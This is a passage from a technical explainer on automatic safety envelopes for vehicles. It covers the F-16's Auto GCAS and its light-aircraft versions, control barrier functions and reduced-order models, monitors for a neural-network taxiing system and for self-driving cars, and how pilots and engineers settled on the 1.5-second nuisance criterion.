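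This count is strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway.

### When the system cannot help

Landing is the most obvious exception, because an aircraft on final approach flies towards the ground on purpose. A system that reacted to every such path would make landing impossible, so Griffin and colleagues limit their claim to crashes with the landing gear up. Their design also ranks avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions, so the system becomes inactive if a recovery might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

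The map can be wrong or too coarse. The Level 1 elevation data that Trombetta used has points roughly 90 m apart, and a sharp peak between two points can be higher than either. Elevation data also describes the ground, so it may leave out masts and cables. An error in the aircraft's estimated position has a similar effect in mountains. On a 30° slope, a horizontal error of 100 m can make the estimated ground height wrong by 58 m, more than the buffer in the earlier example.

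A slow aircraft cannot pull 5 g, because the most lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the airspeed. An aircraft that stalls at 60 m/s in level flight can pull at most (100/60)² = 2.8 g at 100 m/s. Pulling out of a 45° dive then takes about 155 m of altitude, compared with 72 m at 5 g. Below 60 m/s, the wing cannot support the aircraft's weight. The path prediction must account for this limit on lift, or the recovery will start too late.

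A failure on board can also disable the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing the official investigation, reports that an F-16 that crashed in South Korea had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. In under 30 seconds, the aircraft lost several essential systems, including Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's heading and its attitude relative to the horizon. The investigators could not determine the cause of the electrical failure. The pilot lost the protection of Auto GCAS when already in difficulty, but the crash does not show that a working system would have saved the aircraft.

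Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) describes another accident, on 11 December 2023. The aircraft's combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in poor weather, and so did its backup. The pilot ejected safely. Auto GCAS starts each computing cycle by finding the aircraft on the map, which it could not do accurately after a failure like this.

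Another fatal crash resembles the 2016 rescue but provides little evidence about the system. In April 2018, a pilot in the Air Force's Thunderbirds display team blacked out five seconds into a descending half-loop, when the load had reached 8.56 g. According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, he made no deliberate inputs for about five seconds and began to move the controls about one second before impact. By then he could not have recovered, since even a 5 g pull from a 45° dive at 200 m/s takes nearly four seconds. The report's executive summary attributes the crash to the blackout and does not mention Auto GCAS, so the crash cannot be counted as a failure of the system.

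### Several ways out for larger aircraft

Transport aircraft cannot pull 5 g. At 2 g, recovering from a 45° dive at 200 m/s would take 1,047 m of altitude, compared with 288 m at 5 g. A system that relied on a straight pull-up would have to intervene so early that it would often interrupt normal flying in mountains.

Trombetta addressed this by predicting several escape paths and waiting until none was clear. Suppose a climb straight ahead must begin within 2 seconds, a climbing left turn within 4 seconds and a climbing right turn within 7. A system that can only climb straight ahead must act within 2 seconds, while one that can perform all three manoeuvres can leave the pilot in control for nearly 7 seconds and then turn right. Adding a manoeuvre cannot shrink the recovery region and may enlarge it, as it did for the aircraft that could turn either way.

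With a team from the Air Force Test Pilot School, Trombetta tested versions with three and five paths in a Learjet, which avoided simulated terrain taken from a digital map. He then compared the chosen paths with the mathematically best escape, which takes too long to compute in flight. Three paths were enough for an acceptable system, provided each included a climb. He recommended that a future version control the climb angle more precisely and keep checking the terrain during the escape.

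### The version for light aircraft

*NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (Kamlet, 2018) reports that NASA was working to bring the fighter technology to small private aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, has since paid for two studies of NASA's software.

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes connecting the software to a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle. Certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g, and the team had expected an effective system to need more. The first flight tests suggested that having several escape paths can make up for much of the lower g limit. For example, a light aircraft climbing at 5° gains 87 m over a kilometre, so it cannot outclimb a 10° slope, which rises 176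 m, but it may have room to turn away.

In 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, the system rarely intervened without need, and it avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents. The tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software, and LeClair and colleagues describe the campaign as limited in scope.

Most of LeClair and colleagues' report deals with how the FAA could certify such a system. Any device that can take control of an aircraft could cause a crash, so requiring zero risk would rule it out. They propose using the risk ratio, which is the risk with the system divided by the risk without it. This measure is already applied to systems that prevent mid-air collisions. If the system saved 95 of 100 aircraft that would otherwise hit the ground but caused 2 new crashes, the ratio would be 7/100, or 0.07.

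They also recommend keeping the collision system separate from the autopilot's limits, so that the autopilot moves the controls only at normal rates whatever the collision system commands. A faulty command would still be dangerous near the ground, so the pilot must be able to disconnect the system at once. Their proposal is not FAA policy.

In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) measured how well another version of the software protects a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft. They simulated more than 60,000 random situations with varying speed, attitude, wind, terrain and map errors. The system prevented a crash in 98.45% of them. Many of the failures happened close to stall speed or in very steep mountains.

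| Escape manoeuvre | Share of cases protected |
|---|---|
| Climbing right turn | 98.78% |
| Straight climb | 97.65% |
| Climbing left turn | 96.61% |

Hook and colleagues traced the weaker result for left turns to the path prediction, which differed from the aircraft's simulated path in those turns. Such an error would matter in any system of this kind, because the program checks only the terrain near its predicted path.

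The researchers ran the system on records of more than 8,000 Cessna flights near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles, covering over 3,000 hours. It would have taken over unnecessarily at least once in 34% of the flights. Nearly all of these interventions came near airports, many during training or repeated landing practice. The software is supposed to suppress interventions near runways. This feature reduced the number considerably, but it did not always work.

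LeClair and colleagues found far fewer unneeded interventions, but the two results are hard to compare because the software versions and the flying differed. Hook and colleagues also had to reconstruct details such as bank angle from recorded positions and speeds, and at least one false activation came from an error in the recorded altitude. Even so, most pilots would not accept a system that interrupted close to a third of flights. There may be some room for improvement, because most recoveries in the simulations began with a comfortable gap above the ground. A later trigger would reduce unneeded interventions but leave less margin for errors in the path prediction.

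### A design without a simulated path

Simulating a recovery in every cycle takes computing power, and designers often simplify the model of the aircraft to keep up. Altunkaya and Ozkol instead use a control barrier function based on the aircraft's present height above the buffer, which they call b. As with the car's distance to the wall, the control input, here the pitch command, appears only in the second rate of change, so their condition includes both the first and the second:

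b″ + k₁b′ + k₀b ≥ 0

Here b′ is the climb rate, b″ is the vertical acceleration, and k₁ and k₀ are positive numbers that the engineer chooses. In a steady 45° dive at 200 m/s, b′ is −141 m/s and b″ is zero.

With k₁ = 1 and k₀ = 0.25, the condition begins to restrict the pilot about 565 m above the buffer. That is two seconds before a 5 g pull becomes necessary, so an alert pilot would find it intrusive. With k₁ = 2 and k₀ = 1, the condition begins to act at 283 m, which is too late for a 5 g pull that needs 288 m. No single pair of values works well at every speed and dive angle. Altunkaya and Ozkol therefore make the condition depend on pitch angle, bank angle and airspeed, with settings that they optimise in advance. They want the aircraft to start its recovery late, pull as hard as it safely can and just reach the buffer.

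Further barrier functions check each recovery command and keep the load, bank angle and angle of attack within limits. The F-16's existing system must stay within the same limits, but Altunkaya and Ozkol wanted a single published design that covers both the limits and the timing of the recovery.

In tests on a detailed computer model of an F-16, which included limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move, the method recovered the aircraft in 499 of 500 random dives. The researchers attribute this to the method's formal proof of safety. If the proof is valid, the dive that ended in a crash did not meet its assumptions. The design has a stronger mathematical basis than one that relies on a simulated pull-up, but it has not been tested on a real aircraft, with an inaccurate map, or with a pilot who objects to being overruled.

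## Why vehicle envelopes need so few variables

A complete description of an F-16 in flight would include the bending of its wings, the fuel moving in its tanks and the airflow over every panel. Guardrails, the safety filter tested on the X-62 VISTA, described the aircraft with eight numbers, and the car and the wall needed only two. Four claims together could explain why so few are enough:

1. The harm is geometric, so it depends on where the vehicle is and not on why it got there.
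2. The laws of mechanics link the vehicle's present state to its future position.
3. Inner control loops hide the machine's fast, complicated behaviour.
4. One fixed recovery manoeuvre replaces a search over all possible ones.

### The eight variables of the VISTA model

A rigid aircraft can move along three axes and turn about three axes. Each of these six motions is described by a position or angle and its rate of change, which makes 12 variables. Singletary and colleagues used a reduced-order model, derived from the aircraft's equations of motion, that keeps only the variables needed to assess safety.

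| Variable | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Roll angle φ | P + (Ng/V) sin φ tan θ |
| Pitch angle θ | (g/V)(N cos φ − cos θ) |
| Heading ψ | Ng sin φ / (V cos θ) |
| Position north | V cos θ cos ψ |
| Position east | V cos θ sin ψ |
| Altitude H | V sin θ |
| Roll rate P | (commanded roll rate − P)/τ₁ |
| Load factor N | (commanded load factor − N)/τ₂ |

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, V is the airspeed, and τ₁ and τ₂ set how quickly the aircraft responds to commands. The model keeps seven of the 12 variables: three for position, three angles and the roll rate. It drops the pitch and yaw rates and the three variables that describe the aircraft's motion through the air, and adds the load factor.

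In a level turn at 200 m/s with a 60° bank, the heading changes by 4.9° a second, so the 180° backup turn would take 37 seconds and have a radius of 2.35 km.

Each simplification discards something real:

| Simplification | What it discards | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is a point mass | Size, shape and bending | A wingtip can be 5 m closer to an obstacle than the model's point |
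| Angle of attack and sideslip are zero | The difference between where the nose points and where the aircraft goes, and therefore stalls | At 200 m/s, level flight with the nose 5° up would count as a climb of 17 m/s |
| Roll rate follows its command with a simple lag | Control surfaces, actuators and control software | The real roll response can differ from the smooth curve in the model |
| Load factor follows its command with a simple lag | The same machinery for pitch | The measured load overshot its limits by a fraction of a g |
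| Gravity and load factor are the only accelerations | Separate effects of thrust and drag | The model cannot predict how a throttle change will affect the path |
| No equation for airspeed | Slowing in hard turns and speeding up in dives | Flying 10% faster makes the turn 21% wider |
| No wind | Drift | A 20 m/s wind towards a geofence carries the turning aircraft about 380 m further towards it |

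With the wings level, three variables remain: altitude, pitch angle and load factor. This version leaves out roll, roll rate, heading and map position, so it can describe a dive towards a flat floor but not a turn or a hill ahead. The height-loss formula for the F-16's 5 g pull-up uses the same pitch equation but also assumes that the load builds up instantly, which leaves two variables, the same number as for the car.

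### Harm that depends on position

The safety functions in the VISTA tests are short. For the floor, the function h is the altitude minus the minimum altitude. For the geofence, the team started with the distance to a line on the map and converted it into a time to collision. The smallest individual margin can serve as the margin for all the limits together. Speed, pitch and bank angle matter because they affect where the aircraft will be next.

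Taxiing can need even fewer variables. One safety requirement in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) uses only the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, which must stay below 2 m. Avoiding obstacles on the runway is a separate requirement.

Position alone doesn't determine whether every situation is safe, so ground collision systems need extra rules for landing. On a road, a car may reasonably drive over a plastic bag but not over a child in the same place. The load limit restricts g-force rather than position, and a 4 g cap uses one measurable number to approximate the risk of blackout, which also depends on how long the load lasts and on the pilot's condition.

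### Motion that follows from mechanics

None of the rates of change in the VISTA equations depends on the aircraft's position. The aircraft turns the same way over Nevada as over California, so engineers can leave out any position coordinate that the safety question doesn't involve. To keep an aircraft that is free to bank above a flat floor, the envelope needs only five of the eight variables: altitude, pitch, roll, roll rate and load factor.

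Vehicle envelopes need few variables partly because the laws of motion are the same everywhere and partly because the model is an approximation. It leaves out the effect of altitude, where thinner air changes how an aircraft responds.

Mechanics is less helpful for predicting people. A pedestrian standing 2 m from a car's path could walk into it in little more than a second, or could stay on the pavement. Physics limits how fast the pedestrian can move but can't predict whether they will step out. A filter designed for the worst case would slow the car for almost everyone near the road.

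### Inner loops and model error

Guardrails commands a roll rate and a load factor. Another module converts the load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers of control software compute how to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The model represents all this with two lags. If the time constant τ₂ were half a second, a pull from 1 g to 5 g would reach 3.5 g after half a second and 4.8 g after a second and a half.

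*Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) distinguishes the reduced-order model from the full-order model, which represents the physical system and is usually high-dimensional and only partly known. A safe command for the reduced-order model protects the real vehicle only if the vehicle follows it closely enough. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) proves one condition for this: the tracking error must shrink faster than the barrier condition lets the safety margin shrink.

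For example, suppose a warehouse robot is a distance d from a wall, and its filter commands a speed of αd, with α = 0.5 per second. At 2 m, the command is 1 m/s. A robot that obeyed perfectly would keep slowing down and never touch the wall. Now suppose the robot starts with an excess speed e above the command, and its inner loop shrinks the excess at a rate λ. A combined margin accounts for both the distance and the tracking error:

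h = d − e/(λ − α)

If λ is greater than α, this margin shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero, provided it starts above zero. *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) calls a combination of this kind a composite barrier function. For a robot that starts 0.6 m/s too fast:

| Rate at which the excess speed shrinks, λ | Starting distance must be more than |
|---|---|
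| 2 per second | 0.4 m |
| 1 per second | 1.2 m |
| 0.6 per second | 6 m |
| 0.4 per second | no distance is enough |

A good inner loop therefore lets engineers ignore the motors and wheels almost completely, while a slow one makes the simplified model unsafe.

The result also assumes that the error eventually disappears, but *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024) points out that this never happens in practice. If the robot always moves 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, it will pass the wall's position and head for a point 0.2 m beyond it. Engineers can correct for this by making the filter aim for a point 0.2 m short of the wall. Safety then depends on a margin instead of an exact proof, and the margin is only as good as the engineers' estimate of the largest possible error.

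The same reasoning applies to the VISTA. If the wind never exceeds 20 m/s, moving the geofence inwards by about 380 m would cover the drift in the turn described earlier. In a stronger wind, the guarantee would no longer hold. Hobbs and colleagues suggest including such uncertainty in the model itself.

Singletary and colleagues justify using simple models by citing successful work on drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots. This makes their approach credible, but a numerical guarantee for the F-16 would also need a limit on how far the aircraft can depart from the model. *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures* (2026) identifies another problem, topological obstructions. These are features of the overall shape of a system's state space that rule out certain simplified models, however well engineers tune the controller.

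### What a fixed manoeuvre saves

Simulating the 37-second backup turn takes 370 steps of a tenth of a second each. Each step updates eight variables, for about 3,000 updates in total. A grid over the same eight variables, used to find the best escape from every state, would have 10¹⁶ cells.

A fixed manoeuvre makes it practical to keep many variables, as in the 240-variable simulation of Black-Box Simplex. Low dimension is therefore much less important for checking a single recovery than for computing the largest safe set on a grid, where it is essential. Singletary and colleagues still preferred a simple model because detailed aircraft models are nonlinear and contain uncertain parameters, which makes them hard to use for control design.

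Designers also have to find a backup manoeuvre that works. The VISTA's backup turn is designed for an upright aircraft. Singletary and colleagues tuned it in extensive simulations and asked pilots how it felt. For a car, the obvious choice is braking to a stop, but that would be a bad choice on a railway crossing.

### Cameras and the missing state

All these calculations start from a known state. In an aircraft, satellite navigation and inertial sensors supply position and motion as a short list of numbers, and the terrain comes from a stored map. A map of a 100 km by 100 km area with points 90 m apart contains about 1.2 million elevations. The terrain is complex, but it does not move, so engineers can measure it in advance and leave it out of the state.

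A camera makes the vehicle more complex because software has to reduce each image to the few numbers that the controller needs. A one-megapixel colour image contains three million numbers. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet reduces them with a neural network, which uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline and how far its heading is from the direction of the runway. A handwritten controller then uses these two estimates to steer.

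*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet, which Boeing had developed for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, in a flight simulator. The aircraft was supposed to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. In most tests it started up to 8 m to one side and up to 30° off course, and had ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and then stay there until the 30-second test ended.

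In over 4,000 runs with random positions, weather and times of day, the original system met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1% of runs. It did badly in the dim early morning, where another runway crossed the markings, and on clear afternoons when the aircraft's shadow entered the picture. Turning off shadows in the simulator removed the irregular afternoon results.

The team then repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, and every run succeeded. The two-variable description and the controller were good enough, and all the failures came from estimating those two variables from images.

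Retraining helped, but not enough:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New scenes spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that this TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing didn't intend to deploy. They could find the causes of the failures because only six quantities varied in their simulated scenes. Real conditions also include runway repairs, puddles, snow and dirty lenses.

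### Monitors for the taxiing aircraft

Another team in the DARPA programme accepted that the network would sometimes be wrong and built monitors around it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three independent estimates of the distance from the centreline. The first comes from adding up GPS velocities, the second from finding the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third from adding up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector continually picks the estimate with the smallest uncertainty.

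The inertial estimate is useful only for a short time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 1.5 m after about 17 seconds, which is the full width that Fremont and colleagues' tests allowed on one side. The system therefore starts the inertial estimate from the best recent GPS or camera estimate and uses it only when the other two are unavailable.

The system then commands the aircraft to proceed at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft doesn't have to stop on the runway at every doubtful reading. A fourth monitor checks whether the current images resemble the training data, which helps the system decide when to return to normal speed.

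The team tested the design with badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and used to taxi at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and used to taxi at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The tests show that the design can catch a faulty network, but they don't give a failure rate. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They could for taxiing because the number the network produces can also be obtained from GPS or a painted line.

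Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, expected the first neural networks certified for critical aircraft functions to take a few numerical inputs with known limits rather than images. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) works towards using images. Its network estimates the uncertainty of each feature it locates, and a check adapted from GPS receivers looks for inconsistent measurements. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has also demonstrated automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan, in a project with the European aviation regulator to work out requirements for such systems.

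### Cars that miss an obstacle

No stored map shows everything that might be in a car's way. Perception Simplex, a version of the Simplex architecture for self-driving cars, therefore adds a simple obstacle detector to the learned driving software. The detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and engineers can prove that it will detect any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance.

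Suppose the smallest obstacle the detector is guaranteed to find is 0.2 m plus 1 cm for every metre of distance. It will then find any 0.7 m obstacle within 50 m. If the lidar scans twice a second and the brakes can slow the car by 8 m/s every second, the car can safely drive at up to about 88 km/h. The proof reduces thousands of laser measurements to one distance, but it covers only whether an obstacle is there, not what it is.

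The detector brakes for anything close enough, including objects beside the car's lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this unnecessary braking by letting the detector use lane positions from the learned software. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those further to the side.

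They tested the idea in simulation by making the learned software miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each combination:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in a nearby lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, both safety systems stopped the car, which ended the run. In a separate simulator, the safety layer could also pass the obstacle's location back to the planner. The car then changed lanes in time and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

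Bansal and colleagues argue that the safety layer can use unverified lane data if a lane error can't cause an obstacle-detection error or the reverse. Safe driving already depends on correct lane detection, just as it depends on working brakes. They forbid the safety layer from using data that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both.

Bansal and colleagues exclude cases where both functions fail at once from the guarantees of both designs, but their formulas can be used to calculate the risk. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 20% of the time, a missed obstacle alone does so 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. When both errors occur, the chance of a crash is 20% under Perception Simplex, 56% under Synergistic Simplex and 92% without a safety layer. How much this matters depends on how often both errors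 occur together, and glare or heavy rain could affect lane and obstacle detection at the same time.

The proof also assumes that the sensors work and the obstacles don't move. It still holds if an obstacle is moving away from the car, as traffic ahead on a motorway usually is, but not if another car or a pedestrian is crossing the road.

### A false number on Qantas Flight 72

Sensor faults can make an envelope dangerous even when no camera is involved. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 ft between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

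The computers were protecting the aircraft from a stall, which happens when the angle of attack becomes too large. They normally averaged the readings from sensors 1 and 2. If either reading differed too much from the median of all three sensors' readings, the computers kept the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third sensor.

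A false spike triggered this pause, and a second spike was present when the pause ended. The true angle was about 2.3°, but sensor 1 gave 50.6°, so the average came to about 26°. One protection added 4° of nose-down elevator and another added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks could not affect the aircraft's pitch.

A real angle of 26° would have justified pushing the nose down, so the fault was in the estimate of the state, not the idea of a limit. Taking the middle of the three readings would have ignored the false one, but Airbus had avoided this because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage and could both be wrong if the aircraft flew slightly sideways.

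The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had made an aircraft pitch down. Airbus redesigned the algorithm. An envelope with few variables is easier to check, but a large error in any one of them can trigger the wrong action.

### How much was found and how much was engineered

The most important simplifications come from nature rather than engineering. Crashing into the ground damages an aircraft whatever the pilot intended, and 12 variables describe the motion of any rigid body.

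Aircraft behave almost like rigid bodies because their builders make them stiff. The F-16 is unstable by design at many speeds, and its flight computers constantly correct it. Without those corrections, the simple lags in the VISTA model would not describe the aircraft. Engineers built these inner control loops so that pilots could fly the aircraft, and the designers of safety envelopes could use them too.

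Reducing the variables from 12 to eight, and then to three, was therefore mostly engineering, as was making them measurable. Auto GCAS uses satellite navigation, inertial sensors and terrain maps, so it doesn't have to interpret camera images. Engineers control their own car's brakes and steering, but on a public road the car also has to recognise pedestrians and allow for what they may do next.

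## How people came to agree on where the boundary lies

The laws of motion and the aircraft's limits determine which states it cannot recover from. In a 45° dive at 200 m/s, a recovery that takes one second to roll and then pulls 5 g uses about 429 m of height, so an aircraft that starts it any lower above flat ground will crash. People still have to choose how far above 429 m the system should take over. Taking over at 430 m would save the aircraft with a metre to spare, while taking over at 2,000 m would make low-level attack practice impossible.

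The figure depends on one human decision, how hard the aircraft may pull. At 7 g the figure would fall to about 335 m. Air Force Magazine reports that the first pilot the system saved pulled back on the stick himself and reached 7 g. But once engineers have fixed the manoeuvre, they can calculate the edge of the recovery region, leaving only the margin in front of it to settle.

### Why preventing collisions came last

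The developers of Auto GCAS followed three requirements, ranked by priority. Hobbs and colleagues list the detailed rules under each, and Airman Magazine gives the Air Force's wording.

| Priority | Requirement | Some of the detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | Never make the aircraft uncontrollable or exceed the pilot's limits. Stay inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or after a failure in a supporting system. Let the pilot interrupt a recovery. |
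| 2 | Do not interfere | Stay inactive during landing. Allow low flying, ground attack, air combat and close formation. Let the pilot choose the level of protection or switch the system off. |
| 3 | Prevent collisions | Start a recovery when the predicted path meets the terrain plus its buffer. Stop as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. |

The order matters when the requirements conflict. If the navigation system fails and the computer can no longer determine which way up the aircraft is, a recovery might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system stays inactive under the chosen order, which leaves the pilot no worse off than in an F-16 without it.

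Avoiding interference should outrank avoiding a crash because pilots can switch the system off. Acting earlier leaves more room for error, but it can also annoy pilots. Suppose a system that acts early would prevent 98% of ground collisions if left on, but annoyed pilots turn it off on a third of their flights. If crashes are equally likely on every flight, it would prevent only about 65%. A system that acts later, prevents 90% and stays on would save more aircraft.

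Experience with warning systems supports this reasoning. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that some pilots turned the equipment off to avoid false warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems and its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The FAA VAIL Project's guide to open-source versions of the software, *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, adds that frequent false recoveries could distract or disorient a pilot.

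The developers did not take the ranking literally, which would have meant favouring a system that never acts, because such a system would never cause harm or interrupt anyone. Skoog words the first requirement as acting only with "reasonable certainty" that the manoeuvre will not make matters worse, which leaves room for some risk. Ranking prevention last does not seem to have reduced protection much. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the F-16 had no ground collisions of this kind in the more than eight years after the system's installation.

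### Flying at the ground to find the margin

To avoid interfering, the engineers needed to know when a pilot would find a recovery too early. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various dive angles, bank angles, airspeeds and load factors. Each pilot started an aggressive recovery when waiting any longer would have felt uncomfortable. After each run, the pilot rated the timing of the recovery, their own anxiety, and how precise and aggressive the manoeuvre was.

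Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, explain that the anxiety rating helped identify runs in which the pilot had accidentally pulled up sooner or later than intended. They date the flights to 1997 but cite a 1996 report for the results. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, mention that such criteria can be developed using a recovery that the pilot triggers and the aircraft then flies. This separates the pilot's choice of when to recover from the pilot's skill in pulling up.

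The engineers expressed the results as time available, the seconds left before a recovery would only just clear the ground. A single value of 1.5 seconds approximated them well across the conditions. An automatic recovery that begins with less than 1.5 seconds left does not count as a nuisance activation, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Earlier work had tried to define nuisance activations by height above the ground. The problem with height becomes clear from the formula for a 5 g pull, with one second allowed for the roll:

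| Speed | Dive angle | Lowest height for a recovery | Height 1.5 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 30° | 234 m | 384 m |
| 200 m/s | 45° | 429 m | 641 m |
| 200 m/s | 60° | 653 m | 913 m |
| 300 m/s | 45° | 860 m | 1,178 m |

A system that always acted at 860 m would only just save the fastest aircraft in the table, and would interrupt the pilot in the 30° dive more than six seconds before the last possible moment. Skoog therefore calls time a better measure than distance, because it accounts for speed, dive angle and what the aircraft can do. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude instead of terrain scanning, according to Air Force Magazine.

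The criterion works only if the recovery is aggressive. In the 45° dive at 200 m/s, a 2 g pull would have to start over five seconds sooner than a 5 g pull, which an F-16 pilot would find far too early. Niedober and colleagues argue that the 1.5 seconds should hold for every type of aircraft, because an aircraft's performance affects the recovery but not how long beforehand a pilot becomes uneasy. That is plausible for pilots who know their aircraft well, but a study of F-16 flying cannot establish it for private pilots or airline crews.

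The same number implies that a useful warning system will sometimes annoy pilots. Earlier research had found that an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react and begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning must sound while pilots still consider any intervention premature.

### Fitting the errors into 1.5 seconds

Pilots' comfort limits how early the system may act, and errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's estimated position and the predicted path limit how late. The designers could satisfy both limits only because they kept the errors within the 1.5 seconds, which Niedober and colleagues call the system's error budget.

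At 200 m/s, a 50 m buffer uses up very different amounts of that budget:

| Dive angle | Height lost per second | Time taken up by a 50 m buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 141 m | 0.35 s |
| 20° | 68 m | 0.7 s |
| 10° | 35 m | 1.4 s |
| 5° | 17 m | 2.9 s |

A 50 m buffer hardly matters to the pilot in a steep dive, but in a shallow descent over a valley floor, which is routine in low-level flying, it would trigger a recovery well before the pilot felt any need for one. Auto GCAS therefore has a "norm" mode, with buffers that suit most flying, and a "min" mode, which reduces the buffers for low-level missions and gives less protection. A 25 m buffer would bring the 5° descent back within the budget, at 1.4 seconds.

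Accounts differ on when the system acts. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, gives 1.5 seconds. Burns told Air Force Magazine that her team designed it to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. Her figures fit better with an error budget, since a system that always acted at 1.5 seconds would have no allowance left for acting slightly early. In the 45° dive, her figures correspond to clearing the ground by 35 to 113 m.

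The later test flights used the same measure to keep the crew safe. Skoog planned to begin with at least four seconds available, work down through three and two seconds to 1.5, and stop whenever the crew reached their comfort threshold.

### The off switch and the pilots' trust

Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could switch it off. This option also gave the designers a strong reason to avoid false recoveries. One pilot in an earlier study thought that a single false recovery would make pilots turn the system off.

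Two papers draw on surveys and interviews with 15 test pilots who knew the system well. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because it was reliable in tests and because it levelled the wings and pulled up, as pilots learn to do in training. Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to mark on a graph how much they trusted the system and how capable they thought it was. The 11 who did so at first trusted it less than they thought its capability warranted. With experience, their trust came close to matching the capability they saw, but stayed slightly below it.

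Niedober and colleagues put similar questions to 15 engineers. On a ten-point scale of automation, 80% of the engineers and 65% of the pilots chose level 7 as the highest they would be comfortable with. At that level, the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The choice was surprising for fighter pilots, who value being in control. But nearly all the engineers were flight test engineers, and the pilots had helped develop or test the system, so both groups had reason to think well of it. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias.

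The pilots disagreed about two arrowheads on the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot. The arrowheads move towards each other as a recovery approaches and meet when the system takes over. Supporters said this let pilots make their own recovery first. Opponents feared pilots would use the arrowheads to judge how low they could safely fly. Pilots who tested the system during development generally wanted them off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

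That fear had some basis. Three of the 15 pilots said that having the system would change how they flew, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably because of it. If many pilots did this, they would offset part of the safety the system added. Interviews before deployment could not show whether many would. The research continued after deployment, and a presentation hosted by the National Academies describes interviews and surveys of about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018.

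### Why pilots and engineers could agree

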